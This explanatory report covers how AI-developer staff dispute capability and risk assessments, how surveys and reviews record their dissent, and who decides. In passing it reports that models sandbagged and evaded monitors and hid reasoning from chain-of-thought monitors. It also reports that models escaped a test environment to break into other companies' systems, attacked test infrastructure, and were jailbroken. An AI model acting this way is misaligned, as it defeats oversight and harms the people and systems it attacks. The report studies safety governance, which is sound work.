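# Internal dissent over capability and risk assessments at AI developers

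## What staff dispute when they contest a risk assessment

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test a new model for dangerous abilities before they release it. They check, for example, whether it could help an amateur make a biological weapon, or could break into well-defended computers on its own. Employees do much of the testing, interpret the results and recommend what to do, and senior executives make the final decision. Internal dissent means an employee saying that they disagree with the assessment or with the decision based on it.

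Such disagreement became very public in 2026. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described arguments inside the two companies over whether to release their newest models, or even keep training new ones. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

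These disputes involve both capability assessments, which are judgements of what a model can do, and risk assessments, which are judgements of how likely and how severe harm from the model is, given its safeguards. A model that can write working cyberattacks has a dangerous capability, but the risk also depends on who can use that capability and what safeguards restrict them. Most large developers have published a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds in advance, which are the levels of ability at which the company will apply stronger safeguards or hold a model back. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies with such a framework.

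### From test to release

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, illustrates the process. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three tracked areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the top cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

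Testing at OpenAI starts with automated evaluations. Staff decide beforehand what score would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. They test a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, since a determined attacker would try to get around the refusals. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which can decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper investigation. If the model has crossed it, staff write a further report on the safeguards, and the panel advises whether they are sufficient. The company's leaders accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees them.

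Astra's first worrying results arrived over a few days in early August. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence that followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Staff worried that the model might have seen the answers during training, a problem known as contamination, so they built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in the process. Experts also tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both. On September 1 OpenAI declared that Astra met the Critical threshold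 and, in the same post, that its safeguards were good enough for release. It released the model two days later with a system card, which reports a developer's test results and safety conclusions.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, in which it gives its argument for how large the risk from its models is and whether the benefits justify it. Internal experts draft the report and other staff comment on it. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment.

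### The measurement, the inference, the safeguards and the decision

An employee can object at several points along this path, and people who seem to be having one argument are often having different ones.

Some objections concern measurement, such as whether a test drew out the model's full ability. In an invented example, a biologist watches a model fail a test on laboratory troubleshooting, then sees it pass after she gives it a search tool and a second attempt. She argues that the official score is too low. OpenAI concedes the general point in its framework, which treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use. A model may also sandbag, or deliberately underperform on a test. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of Astra's release, reported that Astra could sandbag without detection in tests where staff pushed it to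 evade their monitors. Measurement errors can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, which was the worry about contamination in ExploitBench.

Staff who accept a measurement may still disagree about what it implies. Suppose that a model breaks into three of the ten hardened systems that a company tries it on. One engineer says that it has crossed the Critical threshold. Another objects that the threshold refers to "many" systems and three is not many. Neither has made a factual mistake. OpenAI's framework leaves such questions to "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. The same disagreement could arise over Astra, since the expert-led attacks that OpenAI described were on one browser and one operating system. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is even harder to apply. One way to meet it is for AI progress to run at twice the rate that Anthropic would expect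 without much help from AI, with automation plausibly explaining much of the increase. Staff have to estimate what progress would have been without AI because they cannot observe it.

Staff may also dispute whether the safeguards are adequate. In another invented case, a security engineer agrees that a model has crossed a threshold but objects that the company tested its misuse filter only against amateurs, when the engineer is worried about a professional criminal group. Staff could raise similar objections to Astra's published results. The model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, a large improvement on Sol's 59%. About one attempt in twelve still got past the model itself, and OpenAI relies on further layers, such as automated classifiers, to catch those.

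A harder question is whether Astra would misbehave of its own accord. OpenAI used the hardest tasks in a cyber test to see whether models would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing the task. Sol tried to in 56% of runs and Astra in none. But OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors read. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's monitors when staff asked it to attempt sabotage. OpenAI put more weight on the good behaviour, and pointed out that the evasion came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to evade. A dissenter could reply that a model able to hide its reasoning might also behave well because it recognises a test. More tests of the same kind would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how far to trust such tests.

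Finally, an employee may accept everything so far and object to the decision, or to the pace of development. A researcher might think the new model is safe enough to release but want the company to wait three months before training its successor, because nobody has had time to study this one. OpenAI has treated pace as a separate question. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) on the latest models it meant to deploy, and a longer hold on its largest planned run. Some of the people who spoke to Mills wanted companies to go further and stop training new models entirely. Others favoured keeping the strongest models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

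Arguments about how fast to develop AI depend heavily on what people expect rivals to do. Anthropic argues in its policy that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections. Two colleagues who agree on every fact about a model can therefore still disagree about whether to train the next one, if one expects competitors to pause too and the other expects them to exploit the pause.

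### Why competent people reach different answers

Engineers in older industries learned much about safety from accidents. An aircraft designer, for example, can check a judgement against decades of crashes and near misses. Stelling and colleagues argue that AI developers cannot count on learning this way, because some potential harms would be irreversible or global and because AI capabilities may improve faster than safeguards. Nobody at an AI company has a long track record of judging catastrophic risks, so there is little evidence of whose judgement to trust.

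The few incidents that have happened are also open to interpretation. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI later concluded from retrospective testing that the safeguards it already used on its public products would have prevented the attack. That finding can be read as reassurance, because the protections existed, or as a warning, because OpenAI had not applied them where they were needed.

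Once a model scores 100% on a test, the test can no longer measure how far the model's ability exceeds it, and staff have to build a harder one or fall back on expert opinion. Tests may also change after a system card is published. On September 22, less than three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI (2026) noted in the card that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

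As models improve, developers need a different kind of argument for their safety. The simplest argument is that a model cannot do the dangerous thing, which a test can support fairly directly. When the model can do it, the developer has to argue that the safeguards will hold or that the model will not try. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It also acknowledged that these arguments would be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and unexpected behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

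The frameworks also do not clearly define how much risk is too much. All twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored below 25% on defining a tolerable level of risk, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The study scored written commitments rather than practice, and at least Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. If a company has never said whether a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster is acceptable, two employees can agree on that estimate and still disagree about the release.

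### The colleague who thinks the risk is overstated

Staff can also make each of these objections to argue that an assessment overstates the risk. An employee may think that a contaminated test inflated a model's score, that a threshold refers to something much worse than what the model did, or that the safeguards block far more than they need to. OpenAI itself acknowledges that too much caution has drawbacks. It estimated that its new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including that of people who defend computer systems. A delay can itself raise the risk if attackers have other tools while defenders are waiting for access.

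The usual reply is that the errors are unequal, because a needless delay wastes money and time while a mistaken release might cause irreversible harm. This is a good reason to lean towards caution when the evidence is poor. But it does not establish how much caution is warranted, and someone could use it against any release, so a colleague can fairly ask for evidence that a particular safeguard is worth the money and time.

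Employees who think the danger is exaggerated are hard to find in the press. *The Irish Times*, in a September report taken from *The New York Times*, drew on a dozen employees across four companies and quoted none who held that view. We can infer little from this about how many there are, because an employee who wants a faster release has less reason to call a journalist, particularly if the company is already moving in that direction.

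### Dissent, whistleblowing, leaking and resignation

Public discussion tends to conflate dissent, whistleblowing, leaking and resigning in protest. An engineer who thinks her company's safeguards are too weak is dissenting if she says so in a comment on the draft risk report. If she discovers that a manager deleted failed test results and reports this to the board or a regulator, she is whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it. She is leaking if she sends the confidential draft to a journalist without permission, and resigning in protest if she quits and publicly explains that the safeguards were the reason. She may do several of these things, and a leak can also be whistleblowing, but each act carries different risks for her and calls for a different response from the company.

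Under Anthropic's policy, staff comments on a risk report go with it to the executives who decide, and afterwards to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with an oversight role. Staff report violations of the policy through a separate process. They can do so anonymously, and the company must investigate and promises to protect them from retaliation. An employee who only thinks the experts have misjudged a threshold is not reporting a violation, and the policy gives her no equivalent promise. OpenAI's framework is somewhat broader, since employees may raise concerns about how the company implements it as well as about violations.

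Most dissent probably doesn't involve an alleged breach of any rule, because the rules leave so much to judgement. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even for steps as serious as pausing development. Commitments worded this way are difficult to violate, so an employee can be right that a decision is dangerous and still have no violation to report.

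The boundary is not always clear, though. OpenAI's 2025 framework, which OpenAI (2026) said in May was still the foundation of its approach, requires the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. When OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, it paused the work that fell short of its new security controls and let other work continue. Someone could find this decision defensible or allege a breach, depending on whether they thought the new controls met the required standard and came soon enough.

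### Incentives on both sides

Commercial pressure favours reassuring assessments, because a release brings in revenue and a delay gives rivals time. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that in November the company cited the competitive disadvantage of a further pause as a reason for industry-wide standards. Employees who own shares also have a personal stake. In September both OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic has since done so. A disaster would hurt shareholders too, but it may never happen, whereas the gains from a launch arrive soon.

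California has gone further and sued OpenAI, alleging that its internal culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested the allegation. The pauses are evidence against it, since they show that OpenAI sometimes accepts a commercial loss.

Safety staff have their own incentives and prior beliefs. A researcher who has warned of a danger for years has a reputation tied to it, and people who choose to work on AI safety probably believed AI was dangerous before they saw the latest test results. They also talk to one another. When a researcher resigned from Anthropic in September over the risks, one colleague wrote in a staff group chat, "It's what we've all been saying", and The Irish Times reports that some AI workers joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed. Staff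 who share chats and letters may have reached the same view independently or persuaded each other, so two dozen worried sources are weaker evidence than two dozen separate assessments would be.

Concern for reputation has also pushed people in the opposite direction. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for AI regulation, told the newspaper that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming too alarmist. He has a cause to advance, but if he is right, some of the sudden rise in public alarm came from people who had been worried for years and now felt able to say so. The evidence for these pressures on safety staff is mostly anecdotal, whereas the developers have described the commercial costs of caution in their own publications.

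## How staff disagreement enters capability and risk estimates

A published risk rating is often just a word or two, such as "low", but many employees' opinions go into it. A minority opinion may appear in the published document or may drop out earlier. Outsiders can follow part of this process at Anthropic, because the company has published a good deal about whether its Claude models could do the work of its own AI researchers. Anthropic worries that a model that could would speed up AI development and bring on many other dangers sooner.

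### Why Anthropic asked its staff

In its *Risk Report* (February 2026), Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "very low", on the grounds that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was still far from being able to replace its researchers. Some of the evidence came from tests. On the hard part of SWE-bench Verified, a public software engineering test, Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 problems on average. Results on two internal sets of research tasks were less reassuring. The model came close to the top score on most tasks in the first set. On the second it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had decided that a score above 0.6 would no longer rule out that a model matched an entry-level researcher.

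The person who designed the tests chose the 0.6 cut-off by judgement. If the designer had chosen 0.65, the same performance would have counted as reassuring. A colleague who disagrees with a cut-off needs to say so early, because once there is a score, people tend to treat the result as a measurement and forget that someone chose the cut-off.

Because the tests were inconclusive, Anthropic relied on its employees' opinions. It also checked whether its models were improving faster than before. It estimated, with low confidence, that progress had been fairly steady over the past year.

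### Sixteen people and one question

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5 each have a section on an "internal model use survey". For Opus 4.6, the company surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. Earlier surveys concentrated on the heaviest users of the models, but this one deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance roles.

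The estimates depend partly on which staff are surveyed. Heavy users know best what a skilled person can do with a model, but they may also be the most enthusiastic about it. Occasional users may never have seen it at its best. Anthropic noted that the new group gave lower estimates of how much the model helped them than heavy users had in earlier surveys.

The main question was whether Opus 4.6 had a better than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, able to take over the job as it stands, within three months. Respondents were to assume that engineers would spend those months improving the model's tools and its scaffolding, the software that lets it plan, remember and act. According to the Risk Report, none of the 16 respondents believed the model met this threshold. They thought it could not manage a vague task on its own for a week and knew too little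 about the organisation to decide what to do first.

METR, which evaluates AI models independently of their developers, obtained the survey questions and asked Anthropic how it had handled the replies. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains that five of the 16 respondents had initially chosen something other than "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic contacted those five and afterwards reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". METR replied that it would have been more accurate to report that fifteen people answered "unlikely" after the follow-up and one gave no direct answer, and it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

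Anthropic had disclosed the five initial answers in the system card for Opus 4.6 but gave only the final result in the Risk Report. Someone who read only the Risk Report would think that the staff had agreed from the start, when almost a third of the group had first given the less reassuring answer.

### Was it right to go back to the five?

It was reasonable to follow up on unexpected answers, because the question combined a job grade, a time limit, a probability and an assumption about future engineering work, and a busy employee could easily have misread it. Someone might have answered whether the model could do most of an entry-level researcher's coding, which is a much lower bar than doing the whole job. Anthropic said the respondents had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model "upon reflection". Respondents who had misread the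 question were correcting an error, but any who changed their minds after hearing from the team that ran the survey may have given way to pressure.

This pressure can be unintentional. Anthropic contacted employees by direct message, so they knew the team could connect their answers to their names. They may also have guessed which answer was convenient. The survey's title referred to ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and its most important table covered capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this framing could lead employees to understate what the model could do. It had no reason to think the follow-up put strong pressure on anyone, but it saw only summaries of those conversations.

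A more serious problem is that Anthropic questioned only the five people whose answers implied a higher risk. Some of the other eleven may have misread the question too. Suppose three of the five had pictured too easy a job, and two of the eleven had pictured too hard a one, perhaps that of a senior researcher. If Anthropic corrected everyone's mistakes, four people would say that the model could meet the threshold, but only two would if it corrected just the first group's. Checking only the higher-risk answers will tend to lower the count, even if every conversation is honest and friendly. Anthropic could have avoided this by going back to people in both groups and publishing the first and final counts together.

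Even sixteen clear answers of "unlikely" would have left some doubt about what the rest of the staff thought. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees holds a view, up to about 17% of all staff could still hold it, at 95% confidence. With 132 employees, the figure falls to about 2%. Anthropic can survey that many people, as it did for a separate study of how its engineers and researchers use Claude. The 16 people Anthropic asked were not a random sample, so the real uncertainty was probably larger.

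None of this means Opus 4.6 was close to replacing researchers. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but relied on evidence from outside the Risk Report.

Anthropic also surveyed staff about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card, one of 18 respondents thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. These results are a little puzzling because Mythos Preview was much more capable than Opus 4.6, yet a similar share of respondents had at first given the less reassuring answer about the weaker model. That supports Anthropic's claim that some of the original five had misunderstood the question. It could also mean that with so few people, the result depends heavily on who answers.

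### Seven estimates and one limit

In a hypothetical case, a company asks seven assessors for the chance that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Its policy requires stronger safeguards if the chance is above 5%. The assessors answer 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 15% and 40%.

The company now has to combine the seven estimates into one. The median, or middle estimate, is 3%, and the mean is 67/7, or about 9.6%. The company could also reasonably use a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest estimates and averages the other five. Another option is the geometric mean, the seventh root of the product of all seven estimates, which reduces the influence of very high ones.

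| Way of combining the estimates | Result | Stronger safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3.0% | No |
| Geometric mean | 4.1% | No |
| Trimmed mean | 5.2% | Yes |
| Mean | 9.6% | Yes |

All four calculations are correct, but what the company does depends on which one it uses. If it decides after seeing the numbers, it can pick the calculation that supports the outcome it wants.

The best method depends on why the assessors disagree. If the company thinks any of the seven might be the one who understands the model properly, but cannot tell which, the mean is the natural choice because it gives each person's view a one-in-seven chance of being right. If the high numbers are more likely to be slips or misreadings, the median is safer because a single wild answer hardly affects it. But the median would also stay at 3% if the most worried assessor raised her estimate from 40% to 90% after finding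 something alarming. The mean has the opposite weakness, since her estimate alone can change it a lot. If she left the panel, the mean of the other six would be 4.5%, and the company would no longer need the safeguards. An assessor who understood this could exaggerate in either direction to get the decision they wanted.

It is important to find out why she said 40%. She may have given the model better tools than her colleagues did and seen it succeed where it had failed for them. Her estimate could then be more informative than the other six together. Or she may have thought the question was about the next two years, and would say 4% once someone explained it, which would lower the mean to about 4.4%. The number alone doesn't show which explanation is true. This is the best argument for following up, provided someone also asks the two people who said 1% what they had in mind.

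If the same seven people filled in the form that Anthropic used, on which the lowest available answer was "<50% chance", all seven would tick that answer. The company could truthfully report that nobody thought the threshold was more likely than not to be crossed. The answers would look unanimous whether the seven estimates ranged from 1% to 40% or were all 40%. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

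If the company published all seven estimates, readers could see that two were above the limit and one was exactly on it, and could apply whichever average they thought right. They could also see changes that the median would not show. If the panel's estimates for the company's next model were 1, 2, 3, 3, 20, 30 and 40 percent, the median would still be 3%, but the mean would have risen to about 14% and three people would now be giving estimates of 20% or more.

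If a company publishes the individual estimates from a panel of seven, colleagues might guess who said 40%, and journalists would probably quote that figure and ignore the rest. Assessors who expect this may give answers that attract less attention. The company could reduce the problem by leaving out names, collecting estimates before the panel meets, and printing a sentence of reasoning beside each number. But a short explanation can also reveal who wrote it, particularly if only one person ran the experiment it describes.

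Anthropic published a spread for one part of its February survey. Asked how much Opus 4.6 increased their productivity, the 16 respondents gave estimates from 30% to 700%. The median was 100%, meaning the middle respondent felt about twice as productive. A median alone would not show that staff who use the same model have very different experiences of it, or very different ideas of what the question means. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave a mean uplift of four times for Mythos Preview. Comparing that mean with the earlier median would not show that the benefit had doubled, because a few answers as high as 700% would raise a mean but barely move a median.

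### Disagreement that a reassuring test can postpone

The February report acknowledges disagreement about automated research in one place, where Anthropic wrote that the probabilities were difficult to assess and that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". Anthropic thought very large effects, such as a lasting change in the global balance of power, were "at least plausible" once AI could do nearly everything human researchers do. It did not give a range or describe the competing views.

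Anthropic could still settle on one rating because the overall risk is the product of two probabilities: the chance that a model can automate research and the chance that doing so would lead to catastrophe. Suppose two colleagues agree that there is a 1% chance the current model has the ability, but one thinks automated research would lead to catastrophe 1% of the time and the other thinks 30%. Their overall estimates are 0.01% and 0.3%, and both might accept the label "very low". If the chance that a model has the ability rises to 50%, their estimates become 0.5% and 15%, and no single label is likely to satisfy them both.

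While models clearly fell short of the threshold for automated research, then, the staff did not need to resolve this disagreement. Anthropic has since become less sure that they fall short. In its August 2026 report, the company still judged that they did, but added that "we are less confident in this assessment", according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Part of the reason, according to an article carried by Webull, is that scores on the company's most concrete tests had again begun to reach the maximum. The statement about the lack of consensus appeared again in August, and readers still could not see how far apart the staff were on a question that had become more pressing since February.

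By then Anthropic had a new test, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) as a collection of problems that staff had run into at the company and already solved. It measures how often a model can find the underlying cause. An unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thinks a model that could fully substitute for its researchers would score about 85%. The new test can distinguish between models again, but the 85% figure is still a judgment. There was less evidence for some other fields. According to Mowshowitz, the estimate that AI was speeding up robotics research by about 10% came from a single interview, so there was no range of estimates to publish.

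### From "very low" to "low"

In the August report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes situations, meaning the risk that its models might act against their developers' intentions and contribute to a catastrophe. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the rating went from "very low" to "low" and that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length, gives the same account. Anthropic thought its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain.

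This was a sensible way to treat uncertainty, similar to choosing the mean over the median in the earlier example. Anthropic's central argument had barely changed, but the company gave more weight to the possibility that the argument was wrong. It is unclear what part staff disagreement played. Some staff may have pressed for the change after the incidents, or everyone may have agreed to it at once.

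The incidents also show that a survey of staff can miss risks that none of them know about. Mowshowitz writes that in one set of evaluations, Anthropic's models had unintended open internet access on 141,006 occasions, and that on three of them a model broke into real websites. Anthropic discovered this only after events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. If it had asked seven assessors beforehand, they might all have given low estimates because none of them knew about the access. A wide spread of estimates means that some assessors must be wrong, but they can also agree closely and all be wrong because they are missing the same fact.

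The size of the change is hard to judge because Anthropic has used its labels loosely. In October 2025 it called the risk from misaligned models "very low, but not fully negligible". In April its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Mythos Preview, described the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, two months before announcing a rise to "low", Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that its overall assessment "remains that risk is low". For the risk from automated research, the company used both "low" and "very low" within a few pages in February, and the Webull article gives the August rating as "low". That may have been a second increase or only a different choice of word.

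Mowshowitz objects that "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definition, and says he would be inclined to choose "medium" for misalignment. Without definitions, it is difficult to know whether he and Anthropic disagree about the danger or about the word. Similarly, two employees commenting on a draft can approve the same sentence without discovering that they disagree, if one thinks "low" should mean less than one in a thousand and the other thinks it should mean less than one in twenty.

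### Criticism printed beside the conclusion

A company can also ask some of its employees to critique an assessment in writing, and publish the critique. Anthropic did this in October 2025. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer would take harmful actions of their own accord, and concluded that it was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released their report with an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger and an independent review by METR.

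Ziegler and Hubinger wrote for the Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for weaknesses in Anthropic's safety work. In the full report, Anthropic (2025) described the exercise as a pilot for a possible future accountability process. The reviewers could see passages omitted from the public version, and the authors made some edits in response to the reviews.

Publishing a review alongside the assessment preserves more of a disagreement than a survey can. An employee answering a survey can say only that a risk seems higher than the company thinks, whereas a reviewer can point to the step in the argument that fails and explain why. Readers know who wrote the assessment and who reviewed it, and can compare the two. However, if the authors accept a criticism and rewrite a passage before publication, the report improves but readers may never learn that anyone disagreed. Including a short list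 of these changes would solve this.

It is also easier to publish criticism when little depends on it. Anthropic had determined that Claude Opus 4, the main subject of the pilot, did not cross the threshold that would have required such a report under its policy, so the reviewers could not have delayed a release. Someone again wrote an internal review for the February 2026 Risk Report, but METR lists the review among the non-public materials it received from Anthropic. Confidential details may have justified withholding it from the public, although in 2025 the company had redacted such details instead.

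The August report did include a printed review, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* notes that Claude wrote it. Mowshowitz found that Claude had raised one of his own concerns, that Anthropic's methods might have led its models to do well on alignment tests without being any better aligned. Claude has no career to protect, but Anthropic trained it, and the report was partly about whether models like it can be trusted. Its review may be a useful extra check, but it cannot show what the staff think.

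Less formal reviews leave even less of a record. Before Anthropic let its staff use Model 2 widely, it held a shorter review that, by Mowshowitz's account, consisted mostly of discussions among key stakeholders. Speed is a fair reason to talk instead of write. But people in a meeting hear one another's opinions before giving their own, and an objection that doesn't persuade the others may go unrecorded unless someone takes careful notes.

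### Other companies

All these surveys and reviews come from Anthropic, so they cannot show whether staff at OpenAI or Google DeepMind are more or less divided. It is unclear whether either company publishes anything comparable. OpenAI's framework leaves the classification of a model to "holistic judgment", a phrase that does not specify how to combine a 1% estimate with a 40% one.

Proposals for greater openness have also focused on things other than staff disagreement. Charnock and colleagues' table of what developers should disclose about the models they use internally includes test scores, how long the models work without human steering, how the company has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and who has access. It has no item for how far the company's assessors disagreed. Adding one would take little work, since a company that has surveyed its staff already has the numbers. Reputation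 is probably the larger obstacle, because a developer that publishes a split vote will look more divided than a rival that publishes only its conclusion.

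## Who decides when assessors disagree

Senior executives at OpenAI and Anthropic decide whether to release a model, even when its assessors disagree. Under both companies' published procedures, the assessors cannot block a release on their own.

### OpenAI

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's staff report a model's test results to the Safety Advisory Group. If the model has crossed a threshold, they also report on its safeguards. The safeguards report is supposed to include any notable limitations of the evidence, so staff who have doubts can record them there.

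OpenAI's leaders appoint the group's members and chair for one-year terms and may reappoint them. The chair makes any final decision the group needs. If, for example, four of seven members think a model's safeguards are good enough and three do not, the chair may side with either camp, and the chief executive receives one recommendation with a rationale. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, but the framework does not require it to record a split or the minority's argument. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, but someone who had warned about a weak safeguard could learn that the group approved it without learning whether anyone had discussed the warning.

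OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leaders can also decide without the advisory group's participation, because OpenAI did not want the group to be able to "filibuster", or block a release by never reaching a conclusion. But OpenAI did not restrict this power to emergencies, which have a separate fast-track procedure, so leaders could also use it when they expect advice they won't like.

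OpenAI's board can reverse an executive decision or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. In a statement for the Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee itself could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group that follows OpenAI's restructuring, agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security.

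These powers are strong, but directors can use them only if they know there is something to review. Under the framework, the committee gets its information from the company's leaders, whose decision it would be reviewing. The leaders have no stated duty to pass on a minority view.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, comes closer to requiring a record of doubt. OpenAI must document why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. The Safety Advisory Group's recommendations inform this document. If the three dissenting members thought that a misuse filter would not stop professional criminals, the document could list an attack by professionals as one of those conditions. That would preserve their point, but readers would not know that three of the seven people consulted thought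 the filter was already inadequate.

OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who prepare the evidence. Under the framework's first version, from 2023, a Preparedness team compiled research and test results and reported regularly to the group. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* describes a later restructuring, in which the company put all safety governance under the group, then chaired by Sandhini Agarwal, and the head of preparedness moved to other work. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team in July and moved its senior members to other teams. OpenAI disputed this, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). A spokesperson told ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026) that the team still existed and that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry,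 and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The two accounts may describe the same reorganisation. For a dissenter, the team's name matters less than whether the specialists can still put their case to the group directly. If they all report to one manager, that manager may settle a disagreement between them before the group hears of it. This would be normal management, and often efficient, but the group would then review the case without knowing that the specialists had disagreed.

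It has also become less clear which decisions the group reviews. Under the 2025 framework, it receives the test results of every covered model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. This could be loose wording in a blog post. It could also be that the group doesn't have time to review every decision, because there are now more of them. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release.

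### Anthropic

Anthropic's policy gives the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Read literally, it requires both to agree, so the officer could stop a release by refusing. But the officer is a member of staff, so the strength of that check depends on how freely the officer can oppose the chief executive.

A minority view has a better chance of reaching executives here than at OpenAI, because they receive the staff comments with the report. An engineer who thinks a filter is too weak can write that down, and the executives get the objection in her own words instead of a committee chair's summary. This only helps people who are willing to comment in writing, and one strong objection among dozens of minor ones could easily go unnoticed.

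The comments also go to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but normally after the executives have decided. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains an exception. The board and the Trust must approve any decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model adds to what already exists. Suppose Anthropic's assessors agree that a new model poses an unacceptable risk because it could help amateurs attack hospitals, but three rivals already sell models that can do the same. The company might argue that releasing its own model would change little. The executives would need approval from the board and the Trust to act on that argument.

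A second approval is sensible here because the marginal-risk argument is easy to abuse. Every developer can point to the others, and total risk may keep rising even though each company thinks its own contribution is small. But the second approval applies only if someone acknowledges that the decision rests on marginal risk. If the executives convince themselves that the model is acceptably safe in absolute terms, no second approval is needed, and an employee who disagrees can only comment.

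OpenAI's framework has a similar provision with different conditions. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's. It must also announce the change publicly. The framework does not require the board to approve the change first, so directors might have no special role in the decision.

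### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, a model that reaches a critical capability level can go on general release only after a governance body has found its safety case adequate. The framework's examples of such bodies are the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

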